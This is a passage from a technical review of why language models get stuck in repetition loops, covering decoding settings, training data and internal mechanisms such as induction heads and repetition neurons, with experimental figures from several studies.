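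Under top-p 0.9, the share of locked units ranged from 71% for Gemma-2-2B to 100% for three of the models. Under pure sampling, it was zero for all eleven models. A unit locks only once every token in it passes the cut-off, which took repeated copies. Half of the sentences had locked after 5 copies in the fastest model and after 71 in the slowest. Chen and Wang supplied the copies themselves, so the test measures what happens once a loop has repeated that many times, but not how often loops get that far.

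Top-p makes loops much rarer than greedy decoding does, as the GPT-2 results show. But once the probability of every token in a loop has passed the cut-off, top-p picks the same tokens as greedy decoding would. The GPT-2 continuations were only 200 tokens long, so there was little time for this to happen, but there is far more when a reasoning model writes 30,000 tokens.

### Temperature and the order of operations

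Temperature affects a lock differently depending on whether the software applies it before or after truncation. The popular program llama.cpp truncates first by default, so temperature changes the probabilities of the surviving tokens but not which tokens survive. The threshold for a lock therefore stays at p, though a low temperature still makes any surviving alternative less likely.

Hugging Face's transformers library applies temperature first. The result is easiest to follow in log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), which are 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about 4.6 for 0.99. With a temperature T of 1 or below, a position is certain to lock if

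log-odds(q) ≥ T × log-odds(p)

With p at 0.9 and T at 0.7, the right-hand side is 1.54, which corresponds to a probability of 0.823. A loop token with a probability of 0.83 would therefore leave alternatives open at temperature 1 but become the only candidate at 0.7. At a temperature of 0.5 the threshold falls to 0.75, which is why "So", with a probability of 0.766 in the earlier "The total is 12." example, became the only candidate at that temperature. The threshold can be even lower if many weak rivals share the remaining probability, because a low temperature reduces their combined share more than it would reduce that of one strong rival.

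In all eleven models, applying a temperature of 0.7 before top-p 0.9 made the typical final lock come earlier, after 3 to 38 copies instead of 5 to 110. Running top-k before top-p can have a similar effect, because top-k raises the loop token's share of the probability.

### Fixed penalties and growing ones

Repetition penalties are the usual way to reopen an exit. The simplest kind subtracts an amount d from the logit of a token that has already appeared, which lowers that token's log-odds by d if nothing else changes. A lock then persists as long as

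log-odds(q) − d ≥ log-odds(p)

A penalty with a fixed maximum therefore only raises the probability at which a loop token becomes the only one that can be sampled. With top-p at 0.9, a penalty of 1 raises that threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, a penalty of 2 to 0.985 and a penalty of 3 to 0.9945. A penalty of 2 lowers a loop token's probability from 0.95 to about 0.72, so other tokens can be sampled again. The same penalty lowers a probability of 0.99 only to 0.93, so the loop token is still the only option.

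Self-reinforcement often raises tokens' log-odds above these higher thresholds. After 200 repetitions, the median log-odds ranged from 6 to 18 across models, so even the lowest median would require a penalty of almost 4. A loop can still break at its weakest token, whose log-odds may be well below the median. A presence penalty subtracts the same amount however often a token has appeared. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of units locked. In the other model, Gemma-2-2B, it left only 19% locked.

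A penalty that grows with every copy can do better, but it also lowers the probability of other words already in the text, including some that might have led out of the loop. The dependable ways out are tokens that have not yet appeared, because the penalty does not affect them. Let r be their combined probability before the penalty. Chen and Wang proved that a loop under top-p is certain to end if the penalty minus ln(q/r) grows without limit at one or more positions in the unit. This condition is met if the penalty itself grows without limit and r stays above a fixed positive value. The decoder's probability for the loop token at that position then falls towards zero, and so does the chance of another copy, which is the product of the token probabilities across the unit.

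Suppose a loop token has probability 0.99 and unseen tokens have a combined probability of 0.001. The lock must have opened by the time the penalty exceeds ln(990) − 2.2, or about 4.7. A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each earlier appearance, so at a setting of 0.5 it would pass that level after ten copies if those probabilities held steady. In practice q keeps rising for a while, so it may take more copies.

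The penalty also has to count tokens over enough of the text. By default, llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens, so no token can count more than 64 times, and the penalty stops growing. In the same ten models, a frequency penalty of 0.5 with that window left 56% to 99% of units locked. When the penalty counted over the whole context, no unit in any model stayed locked through the last ten copies, although temporary locks formed as late as the 86th copy in Qwen3-8B. Every program limits how far back it counts, so the guarantee always depends on that limit. The DRY sampler that Weidmann and colleagues tested can fall into either class, depending on the text that is repeating.

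### What decoding leaves unexplained

If deleted exits were the whole story, turning off truncation should end most loops. Chen and Wang tried this with 24 prompts that asked for structured output such as tables, lists and JSON records, with 15 samples of each and a limit of 3,000 tokens. These are the numbers of loops, out of 360 generations, that ran to the limit:

| Decoder | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
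|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommended settings | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

The recommended settings also use a temperature of 0.6, so the first two rows differ only in truncation. Removing truncation made a modest difference, and for Qwen3-4B the drop from 59 to 53 could be chance. Raising the temperature to 1 made a much larger difference.

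Decoding can prolong a loop by making escape less likely, even if escape remains possible. If the loop token has a probability of 0.99 and there is only one alternative, a temperature of 0.6 cuts the chance of escape at each step from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,100. If that chance stayed constant, about a quarter of loops would last 3,000 tokens, even though escape was possible at every step. The claim that decoders make escape less likely is therefore stronger than the claim that they make it impossible. But 24 of Qwen3-4B's loops ran to the limit with an unaltered distribution, so the decoder can't be blamed for those.

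The account also applies only to verbatim loops, because Chen and Wang's calculation requires the next copy to be known in advance. A correction loop that keeps changing its wording has no fixed text to repeat, so restoring a way out at one token may not prevent the next retraction.

*FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses an upper bound to separate why a loop begins from why it continues. The chance of a long loop is at most the chance of entering one times the highest single-step chance of staying in it, with the latter raised to the power of the number of steps. Because the chance of staying is multiplied at every step, even a slightly higher chance of leaving can shorten loops a great deal. The paper defines escape mass as the probability of leaving the loop among the tokens that top-p keeps, and a lock occurs when this probability is zero.

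They also tested whether changing a couple of tokens could prevent a loop. They generated 1,000 continuations with a Llama model, found where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens there with alternatives from the model's two likeliest candidates, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p 0.9. The greedy result is more convincing because greedy decoding would have reproduced the same loops without the change, whereas a new random draw might have avoided some of them anyway. Many loops evidently depend on one or two token choices that could easily have been different.

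The decoding account does not explain why some models reach such points much more often than others. Lee and colleagues pruned a model (removed parts of the network to save memory) and retrained it briefly. With the decoder unchanged, its repetition rate under top-p rose from 5.9% to between 12% and 15%.

Chen and Wang's results vary even more between models. With temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, Phi-4-mini looped in 121 of 360 structured generations and Gemma-2-9B in only 4. Yet both are easy to lock, since top-p 0.9 locked 99% of the repeated units in Phi-4-mini and 95% in Gemma-2-9B. Some of the gap arises after a loop has begun. When the test started from three copies, Phi-4-mini had an average 47% chance of staying in the loop to the end and Gemma-2-9B about 0.1%, although Phi-4-mini's test texts were shorter. Gemma-2-9B usually gets out before a lock can form, and because the decoder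 was the same, this difference also comes from the model.

The request matters as well. Under its recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured generations and in none of the prose ones.

Size also affects how often models loop with the same decoder. Pipis and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen series looped in 76% of its greedy responses to competition problems, about twice the rate of the 32-billion-parameter model. They regard a higher temperature as a stopgap and look for the cause in what the smaller models failed to learn.

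## Training text as the cause: repetition in, repetition out

A decoder can only use the model's probabilities, which the model learned from text. An article about an army will use the word "army" many times. On the training-text account, a model that learns to predict such writing also learns to repeat, and then repeats too much. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blame "the traits of our language itself". Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that repetition in the training data underlies several of the other proposed causes. A related proposal is that the training objective causes repetition.

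### What maximum likelihood rewards

For each prediction in pretraining, the model incurs a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training minimizes the total penalty, which is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the text under the model, so the method is called maximum likelihood.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, see two flaws in this objective. One is that the penalty depends on the probability of the correct token, not on whether that token ranks first. Suppose two models give the correct next token a probability of 0.30. The first gives 0.35 to a token that has already appeared in the sentence, while the second gives no other token more than 0.10. The penalty is 1.20 in both cases, but greedy decoding repeats the earlier token with the first model and picks the correct one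 with the second.

The other flaw is that the model always predicts from human text during training but from its own output in use. One small error can therefore lead to more, and the training objective never measures this.

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. In the model's greedy continuations, 44% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. The model also predicted repeated words too often when the whole context was human text. In 62% of cases, its top prediction was one of the preceding 128 words, while the actual next word was one of them in 49% of cases.

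They conclude that the model gives repeats and frequent words too much probability. The 62% figure doesn't quite prove this, because even a model with perfect probabilities could show such a gap. If "the" comes next 10% of the time and a thousand rarer words share the rest, the top prediction is always "the". The earlier GPT-2 results also count against the claim, since text sampled from the full distribution ended in repetition about as rarely as human writing does.

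Changing the training objective gives better evidence. Welleck and colleagues used unlikelihood training, which penalizes repeats in the model's own output, to train the same model for 1,500 more updates. Repetition under greedy decoding fell from 44% to 14%, while perplexity hardly changed (from 25.6 to 25.4). Two models can therefore predict human text equally well but differ greatly in how much they repeat, so maximum likelihood does little to determine which one training produces.

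### Words that many other words lead to

Fu and colleagues start from a much simpler model, in which the next word depends only on the current one. This is a Markov chain, and a table of transition probabilities describes it completely. Here is an invented one with four words:

| Current word | to "and" | to "rain" | to "wind" | to "snow" | to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
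| "rain" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| "wind" | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| "snow" | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Inflow** | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A word's inflow is the sum of its column, so "and" has high inflow. Unlike frequency, inflow counts every preceding word equally, however rare.

In the table above, a text at "and" has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 chance of returning to "and" two words later. After "and rain and", the chance that "rain and" comes next is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If every word instead led to each of the other three with a probability of 0.3, every inflow would be 0.9 and these two chances would fall to 0.27 and 0.09, although texts would end just as often. Greedy decoding on the table repeats "and rain" forever. In any such chain, greedy decoding must either end or loop, because it always follows a given word with the same next word and the vocabulary is finite.

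To measure this for a whole vocabulary, Fu and colleagues define an average repetition probability:

R = Σ_k tr(B^(2k)) / (ζn)^k

B is the transition table without the end column, n is the number of words, and ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, tr, adds up the chances that each word leads back to itself. The exponent is 2k because a repetition goes round a loop of k words twice. The proven upper bound on R rises with inflow, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee more repetition, so the theory needs experimental support.

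The researchers merged word pairs with a high transition probability into single units, so that "involved in" became one word. On Wikitext-103, 15.6% of word sequences in the generated text were then repeats, compared with 19.5% for top-p 0.9 with the ordinary vocabulary. Human raters scored the two almost the same for repetition, at 3.40 and 3.38. One sample text from the improved model still has four mentions of a battalion being in "Operation Iraqi Freedom" in 1971.

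The step from Markov chains to real networks is the weakest part of the theory. It assumes that the rest of the context changes the transition probabilities only by small, independent random amounts that average to zero. Self-reinforcement violates this assumption, since every copy of a sentence shifts the probabilities in the same direction. High inflow may help explain why a text returns to the same word, but it can't explain why a loop gets harder to leave.

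### Sorting the training text by repetition

Li and colleagues directly tested whether repetitive training text leads to repetitive output. Their main measure, rep-2, is the share of two-word sequences in a text that are duplicates. "Rain and rain and rain" contains four such sequences but only two distinct ones, so its rep-2 is 50%.

They took equal amounts of text from five datasets: Wikipedia articles, web pages, court opinions, biomedical papers and scientific preprints. They sorted each dataset by rep-2, cut it into six portions with the same number of words, and trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on each portion. The 30 models then continued test passages under greedy decoding.

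Within each dataset, models trained on more repetitive portions wrote more repetitive text. Li and colleagues call the correlation strong but only plot it, without reporting a coefficient. Models trained on different datasets repeated at different rates even when their training text had the same rep-2, so other properties of the text matter too. Some of these properties may also vary between portions of the same dataset, since a very repetitive passage is more likely to be a list or a formulaic legal text.

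The models also amplified the repetition more than tenfold. The training text alone can't explain that increase. Every model used greedy decoding, which probably caused much of it.

### Hiding the earlier copies

A second experiment avoided the problem of comparing different texts. Li and colleagues trained models on complete datasets but hid some repeated words from attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier words to predict the next one. For each two-word sequence that occurred more than once in a training passage, they hid all its occurrences with a probability of 0.6. The model still had to predict the repeated words, but it often couldn't use the earlier copies to do so. For comparison, they trained other models with the same number of randomly chosen words hidden. They hid nothing when the models generated text.

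| Rep-2 of the output (%) | Wikipedia | Court opinions | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.05 | 51.74 | 73.96 |
| Random words hidden | 38.33 | 38.82 | 63.43 |
| Repeated words hidden | 9.78 | 10.15 | 25.24 |
| (Human text) | 3.56 | 2.77 | 4.53 |

Hiding the repeated words removed between two-thirds and four-fifths of the repetition, far more than hiding random words did. In a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia, it cut rep-2 from 54.3% to 11.4%. These results are the best causal evidence for the training-text account.

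But the models became worse at predicting real text. On Wikipedia, perplexity rose from 22.0 to 28.3, but only to 23.5 when random words were hidden instead. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs. About half were grammatical, such as pairs containing "the" or "of". The rest were split about equally between stock phrases like "pair of" and words tied to the subject, such as a lobster's Latin name in an article about that lobster. Hiding the earlier copy noticeably lowered the model's probability only for the subject words. Models evidently learn to look back at earlier text because names and topics recur.

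The experiment kept the training text the same but changed what the model could learn from it. It shows that most of the repetition in these models depends on learning to use earlier copies. This supports the training-text account, but the result would also hold if the cause were a copying mechanism in the network.

### Does repetition explain the other explanations?

Li and colleagues also argue that earlier remedies worked because they happened to reduce what models learned from repetition. They reran two of them on Wikipedia text: Fu and colleagues' merging of high-inflow pairs, and ScaleGrad, a training method that favours words not yet used in the passage. They applied each remedy in full, then only to repeated words, and then to an equal number of words chosen at random.

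| Rep-2 of the output (%) | Merging high-inflow pairs | ScaleGrad |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 47.05 | 47.05 |
| Full remedy | 41.91 | 12.49 |
| Repeated words only | 43.62 | 17.53 |
| Random words | 52.41 | 22.97 |

The argument holds up well for high-inflow pairs. The full remedy merged 31.1% of the words in the training text. Merging only the repeated pairs, which made up 8.1% of the words, gave two-thirds of the benefit, while merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs made repetition worse. But even the full remedy had a small effect, so inflow was not a large part of the problem in these models.

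The ScaleGrad result is less favourable to this explanation. Targeting repeated words worked better than targeting random ones, but targeting random words still removed more than half of the repetition. Something other than repetition in the text must explain that reduction.

Li and colleagues regard the likelihood objective as a superficial explanation, because their models also trained on maximum likelihood but repeated little when copies in the training text were hidden. Welleck and colleagues changed the objective but kept the same training text, and repetition fell by two-thirds. Either change removes most of the repetition, so neither experiment rules out the other cause.

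### Repeated documents

Training data can also be repetitive because it contains many copies of the same documents. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of them unique and the rest copies of a small subset. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, making up a tenth of the training tokens, an 800-million-parameter model performed about as well as one half its size.

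The damage was worst at intermediate amounts of repetition. A model can't memorise a large set it has seen only twice, and memorising a tiny set takes little capacity. In between, memorising is possible but takes a lot of capacity. Hernandez and colleagues use rough numbers to show why training would still lead to it. An 800-million-parameter model has an average penalty of about 2.0 per token, and one half its size about 2.2. If memorising a tenth of the data cuts the penalty on that tenth to zero but makes the model as poor as the smaller one on the rest, the average is 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, which is slightly better than 2.0.

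Repeated data harmed copying most, as measured by how well models predicted the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* pasted 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training data was repeated at the most harmful rate, models did as badly on this test as models up to three times smaller, but their general performance fell only as much as a 1.15-fold reduction in size would explain. The attention heads that carry out copying also deteriorated. Some two-layer models lost self-reinforcement entirely, as their predictions didn't improve from one copy of the paragraph to the next.

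This is close to the opposite of "repetition in, repetition out". A model that is bad at copying should, if anything, be less prone to verbatim loops, though Hernandez and colleagues did not measure loops in generated text. Removing duplicate documents from the training data may improve a model for other reasons, but these results give no reason to expect fewer loops.

### Larger models, chat tuning and reasoning

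Most of the causal evidence comes from small models that researchers trained for the purpose, which generated 128 tokens at a time under greedy decoding. Li and colleagues tested whether larger models stop repeating. In Meta's OPT family, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated a great deal.

They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on instruction data. The datasets included Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, and a set of 50,000 Wikipedia sentences recast as instructions. The models then continued Wikipedia passages.

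| Fine-tuning text | Rep-2 of that text (%) | Rep-2 of the output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.79 |
| Alpaca | 5.54 | 15.08 |
| Both sets | 9.67 | 41.63 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 10.31 | 54.10 |

The order fits the account and may help explain why chat models repeat less than the pretrained models they come from. But Alpaca also differs from Wikipedia in style and purpose, and this experiment had no control comparable to the random-word one.

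Later stages of chat tuning may leave what a model has learned about repetition largely in place. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to repeat more or less, either by imitating example answers or by learning from preferences between answers. They then compared the model's internal activity patterns associated with repetition before and after training. Imitation rotated these patterns by 26 to 28 degrees on average, while preference training rotated them by only 4 to 7.

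Repeating fine-tuning examples can even help a model to stop. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) used long worked solutions to teach Olmo3-7B to reason, keeping the number of training updates fixed. The model finished only 24% of its answers within 30,000 tokens after one pass through a large set, compared with about 89% after 32 passes through a smaller set. They counted unfinished answers, not loops, so some failures may have been long but varied. Still, the examples came from the same collection, so the difference lies in how thoroughly the model learned them.

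Reasoning models further complicate this account. Pipis and colleagues note that loops became less severe as instruction data improved, then returned with reasoning models, whose training text is full of backtracking and reflection. They present this text as a likely influence but did not test whether it causes loops. It could also explain correction loops, since a model trained on many retractions should produce many of its own, but rep-2 would miss a correction loop whose wording kept changing.

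Distillation gives a clearer test for verbatim loops. If the training text were the only cause, a student that learned it properly should loop about as rarely as its teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from text written by QwQ-32B, yet it looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. Architecture may also matter. Li and colleagues noted that nobody had measured its contribution. Vera Zúñiga has since found that models of similar size trained on the same corpus can differ in whether they get stuck on a single token (*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, 2026).

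## The network as the cause: internal machinery that copies earlier text

Li and colleagues' experiment with hidden copies left open whether a copying mechanism in the network causes loops. Transformers, the kind of network behind current chat models, contain parts that copy earlier text. This copying usually improves the next prediction, but according to the network account, it causes a loop when nothing else in the network is strong enough to override it.

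The strongest version of this explanation is called "induction head toxicity". As the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, the parts of the network that copy earlier text come to outweigh the rest in determining the logits, until nearly all the probability falls on the next token of the copy. If this is right, it would explain both self-reinforcement and locks.

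### How a network copies a sequence

An attention head compares the current token with the tokens before it and gives each one a weight. It then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their weights and passes the result to later layers.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can work together to copy a sequence. Suppose the text so far is A B … A, where each letter stands for a token.

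1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of the first B now also carries the information that A came before it.
2. At the second A, a head in a later layer, the induction head, gives most of its weight to positions that come after an A. The first B is in such a position.
3. The induction head copies B from there, which raises B's logit.

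If the decoder picks B, the same steps make whatever followed B the first time more likely. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the heads make "sat" more likely, then "on", and so on to the end of the sentence. The word after that sentence was "The" the first time, so the heads make "The" more likely again, and the copying can start over.

The rule works for any tokens A and B, and Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using repeated strings of random tokens. This fits the earlier evidence that even random strings reinforce themselves. It also fits the earlier evidence that duplicated training documents can damage both copying heads and self-reinforcement.

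Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed abruptly, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. Switching heads off gave causal evidence that induction heads produce this ability in small models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that the mechanism becomes more complex as models gain layers.

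Vera Zúñiga points to work by Aoyama and Wilcox, who found that how often word pairs repeat in the training text determines whether induction heads form. If so, the training-text and network accounts could describe two stages of one process, in which repetitive text leads the model to form copying heads and those heads later produce the loops.

Olsson and colleagues also suggest that induction heads in large models can match similar tokens as well as identical ones, for example when translating a sentence word by word. Such a head might help sustain a correction loop by continuing a pattern of retraction and retrying while the words change. This is speculation because the loop experiments described below all measured repeated words or phrases.

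### Neurons that become active in a loop

Each layer also has a feed-forward part, made up of thousands of simple units called neurons. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for the neurons involved in loops. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four small pretrained models and marked the onset in each text, the point where the repeated passage began for the second time. They compared every neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the onset with its average over the 30 tokens after it.

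A small number of neurons became much more active after repetition began, and the top four in Gemma-2B grew more active as it continued. Most of these repetition neurons were in the last layer, with a second group in the middle of the network. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle group detects repetition and the neurons in the last layer produce it.

Hiraoka and Inui tested whether repetition neurons contribute to looping by taking 100 new looping texts per model and setting the neurons to zero from the point where the repetition began. The number of looping texts fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and fell less when they set randomly chosen neurons to zero instead. They attribute roughly 30% of the repetition problem to repetition neurons and ask what causes the other 70%.

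They also increased the neurons' activity in texts that had not looped, starting at the 51st token, and many of these texts then looped. In an example about kitchen sink drains, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then repeated a passage it had written before the intervention. The neurons evidently made it more likely to copy earlier text, not just to produce words that are easy to repeat. Activating random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so some of the effect came simply from disturbing the network.

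Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, asked how repetition neurons relate to induction heads, and what the model loses without them. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled short sequences, some with a pattern (such as "XHXH") and some without (such as "ZEWF"), and had it label a new one. They switched off either the 31 strongest induction heads, about 3% of all heads, or 250 repetition neurons from one part of the network. In a separate test, they switched off the same kinds of components at the point where each of 100 texts began to loop.

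| Switched off | Drop in share of patterns recognised | Effect on loops |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition neurons, early layers | under 2 points | negligible |
| Repetition neurons, middle layers | 2 to 7 points | fewer |
| Repetition neurons, last layers | 38 to 68 points | up to 40% fewer |
| Induction heads | 53 to 77 points | sharp drop |

The parts of the network involved in loops are largely the ones that let the model learn from examples. Switching off the last-layer neurons also lowered the model's translation score by up to 12 points on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Switching off the middle-layer neurons lowered it by less than one point, so Doan and colleagues recommend switching off only those.

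Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons, which make the model continue it. Switching off both the heads and the last-layer neurons removed over 90% of the model's pattern recognition in three of the five tasks, more than switching off either alone. Doan and colleagues take this as support for their proposed mechanism, but it also suggests that the mechanism is incomplete. If the neurons depended entirely on those heads, switching off the heads would have deactivated the neurons too, and switching off both should have made little further difference.

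Repetition neurons and induction heads don't consistently occur in the same layers either. Hiraoka and Inui found that both were concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B, but they found no strong match in Pythia-2.8B or Llama-3.2-3B.

Other heads are involved besides induction heads. In the test on looping texts, switching off randomly chosen heads also reduced repetition somewhat. Removing more than the top 3% of induction heads made repetition rise again, perhaps because the network was too damaged to write normally.

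### Features that raise and lower repetition

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to redescribe the activity of one layer as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, such as text in Chinese. Researchers can then steer the model by adding a feature to the layer's activity or subtracting it:

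h′ = h + αd

Here h is the layer's activity at one token, d is the direction that represents the feature, and α is the strength. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) first identified the layers that contribute most to repetition. They used prompts like "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer contributed to predicting another "Jack" rather than "Jackson". They then amplified the features in those layers one at a time, and classed a feature as a repetition feature if the resulting text scored at least 0.4 on a 0-to-1 measure of repeated words.

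They then amplified or switched off all the repetition features in a layer and asked questions that call for lists. These are the resulting scores for one layer of each model:

| Model | Unchanged | Other features amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

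The large increases are limited evidence because Yao and colleagues selected the features for increasing repetition. Switching them off is a fairer test, and it lowered the score slightly in this layer of Gemma. The comparison lacks a control in which they switch off other features. On ordinary factual questions, which led to little repetition anyway, switching off the repetition features changed the score by at most 0.03.

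It's also unclear whether these features represent copying. Those that recurred across different sets of questions concerned names, times and mathematics. Strongly amplifying a feature for names might make a model repeat names simply because it keeps returning to that subject. The score can't distinguish this from copying because it counts repeated single words, which can be frequent in a text that never loops.

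*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, starts from real loops. The team trained sparse autoencoders on seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. In Qwen3-8B, each layer's activity at a given token consists of 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder redescribes these numbers using about 64,000 possible features, of which 50 or 100 are active at any token.

The team collected answers in which a model repeated itself endlessly without being prompted to. For each repeated token, they compared the features at its first and last occurrences and picked those that had increased most. For example, if "parcel" appeared 50 times, they compared the first "parcel" with the fiftieth. Because the word is the same in both places, a feature that simply represents parcels can't explain the difference.

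The last copy also comes later in the text, so a feature that merely tracked position could also increase. The paper's examples from Qwen3-8B count against that explanation. One of the selected features rose sharply around the start of a loop and stayed high, but remained near zero throughout an answer that did not loop. A randomly chosen feature stayed near zero in both answers.

The Qwen team then amplified the repetition features in normal answers, and Qwen3-8B began to repeat itself. Suppressing the features in answers prone to looping reduced repetition below its usual rate. This is better causal evidence than Yao and colleagues' amplification experiment, because the Qwen team had chosen the features by observing spontaneous loops, not by their effect on the output.

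Endless repetition and normal repetition turned out to involve the same features, though the team had expected different ones. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-8B to repeat a whole request before answering it, and the features were highly active as the model did so. They were also active when it restated the options in a multiple-choice question as a step towards picking one.

*Qwen-Scope* trained models to keep features for particular languages low, so that the models would stop switching unexpectedly into Chinese, Russian or Korean. It did not do the same with repetition features, because that might make the models worse at repeating things when they should. Instead, it amplified the repetition features to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning.

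### Different routes to the same loop

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested whether a single mechanism causes all verbatim loops. They gave Pythia-1.4B, a small pretrained model, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary sentences and let it continue under greedy decoding. It began repeating itself in about 82% of cases. For each of these "natural" loops, they prepared a second prompt containing only two copies of the repeated passage. Both prompts led to the same loop, so any difference inside the model had to come from how it reached the loop.

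After natural prompts, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start. In the copying setting, the probability was low for the first copy and rose steeply once the text contained two. Two attention heads promoted the loop in both settings, but after natural prompts their effect peaked only once the text contained two copies. Many other heads also contributed a little to the natural loops, and none strongly counteracted them. In the copying setting, a few heads produced most of the repetition, while some others increasingly promoted leaving the loop.

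Top-p sampling also varied the wording more in loops that began from natural prompts than in loops that began from copies, which stayed closer to the greedy text. In one pair, both prompts led to an endless advertisement for a film download. The model kept writing the advertisement when the prompt contained two copies of it, even at p = 1, where top-p discards nothing. When given the natural prompt, it switched to advertising a different film at p = 0.2 and wrote about superhero films in general at p = 0.6.

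These results suggest that a natural loop can start without the copying heads, which then continue it once there is text to copy. But Mahaut and Franzon inferred each head's contribution from its output and did not switch any heads off, so they have not shown that either set is necessary. The two settings also looked more alike in the smallest model they tested, which has 70 million parameters.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, offer a reason why a loop is stable once it has formed. In many current models, the attention score between two tokens depends on their content and on the distance between them, but not directly on where they are in the text. Suppose a loop repeats every P tokens. The content at position t is then nearly the same as at t − P, and the content at an earlier position i is nearly the same as at i − P. The distance is also the same, since (t − P) − (i − P)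 = t − i. So

score(t, i) ≈ score(t − P, i − P)

If the attention heads give almost all their weight to the recent repetitions, they receive nearly the same information on each pass through the loop and favour the same next token. The argument assumes that attention has already narrowed to the repeated text, so it explains why a loop continues but not why it starts. The researchers found that attention narrowed more in smaller models.

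The software that runs a model can make a loop worse. It stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them, and some programs save memory by keeping only the entries that have received the most attention. During a loop, those entries mostly belong to the repeated tokens, so the program may discard the text that could have led the model out of the loop.

### When a model fails to keep repeating

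Despite their copying machinery, some models asked to repeat a single word forever eventually stop and write something unrelated. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues traced this to the attention sink, a mechanism that makes later layers give unusually high attention to the first token of a text. Earlier research had found that attention sinks help models write fluently.

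To create a sink, the network has to identify the first token. In LLaMA-2, heads in the first layer tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself, which distinguishes it from later tokens. A neuron in a slightly later layer detects this difference and adds very large values, which attract attention from the layers above.

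When a text repeats one word many times, as in "poem poem poem …", an attention head that would normally attend to a different token has little to attend to except more copies of "poem". Yona and colleagues proved that as the copies multiply after a fixed opening, the network's representation of the last copy approaches its representation of the word alone. The network then falsely marks the repeated tokens as if each were the first, and its normal processing breaks down.

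This took about 450 repeats in LLaMA-1 7B, about 1,000 in LLaMA-2 7B, and about 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. When Yona and colleagues switched off the responsible neurons, the abnormally large values shrank. Their patch, which holds the neuron at its ordinary value for every token after the first, prevented the failure and changed LLaMA-2's scores on five standard tests by at most one point. Mistral-7B lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on each of the five. Some words never triggered the effect in LLaMA-2, and the detailed behaviour of the first layer was specific to that model.

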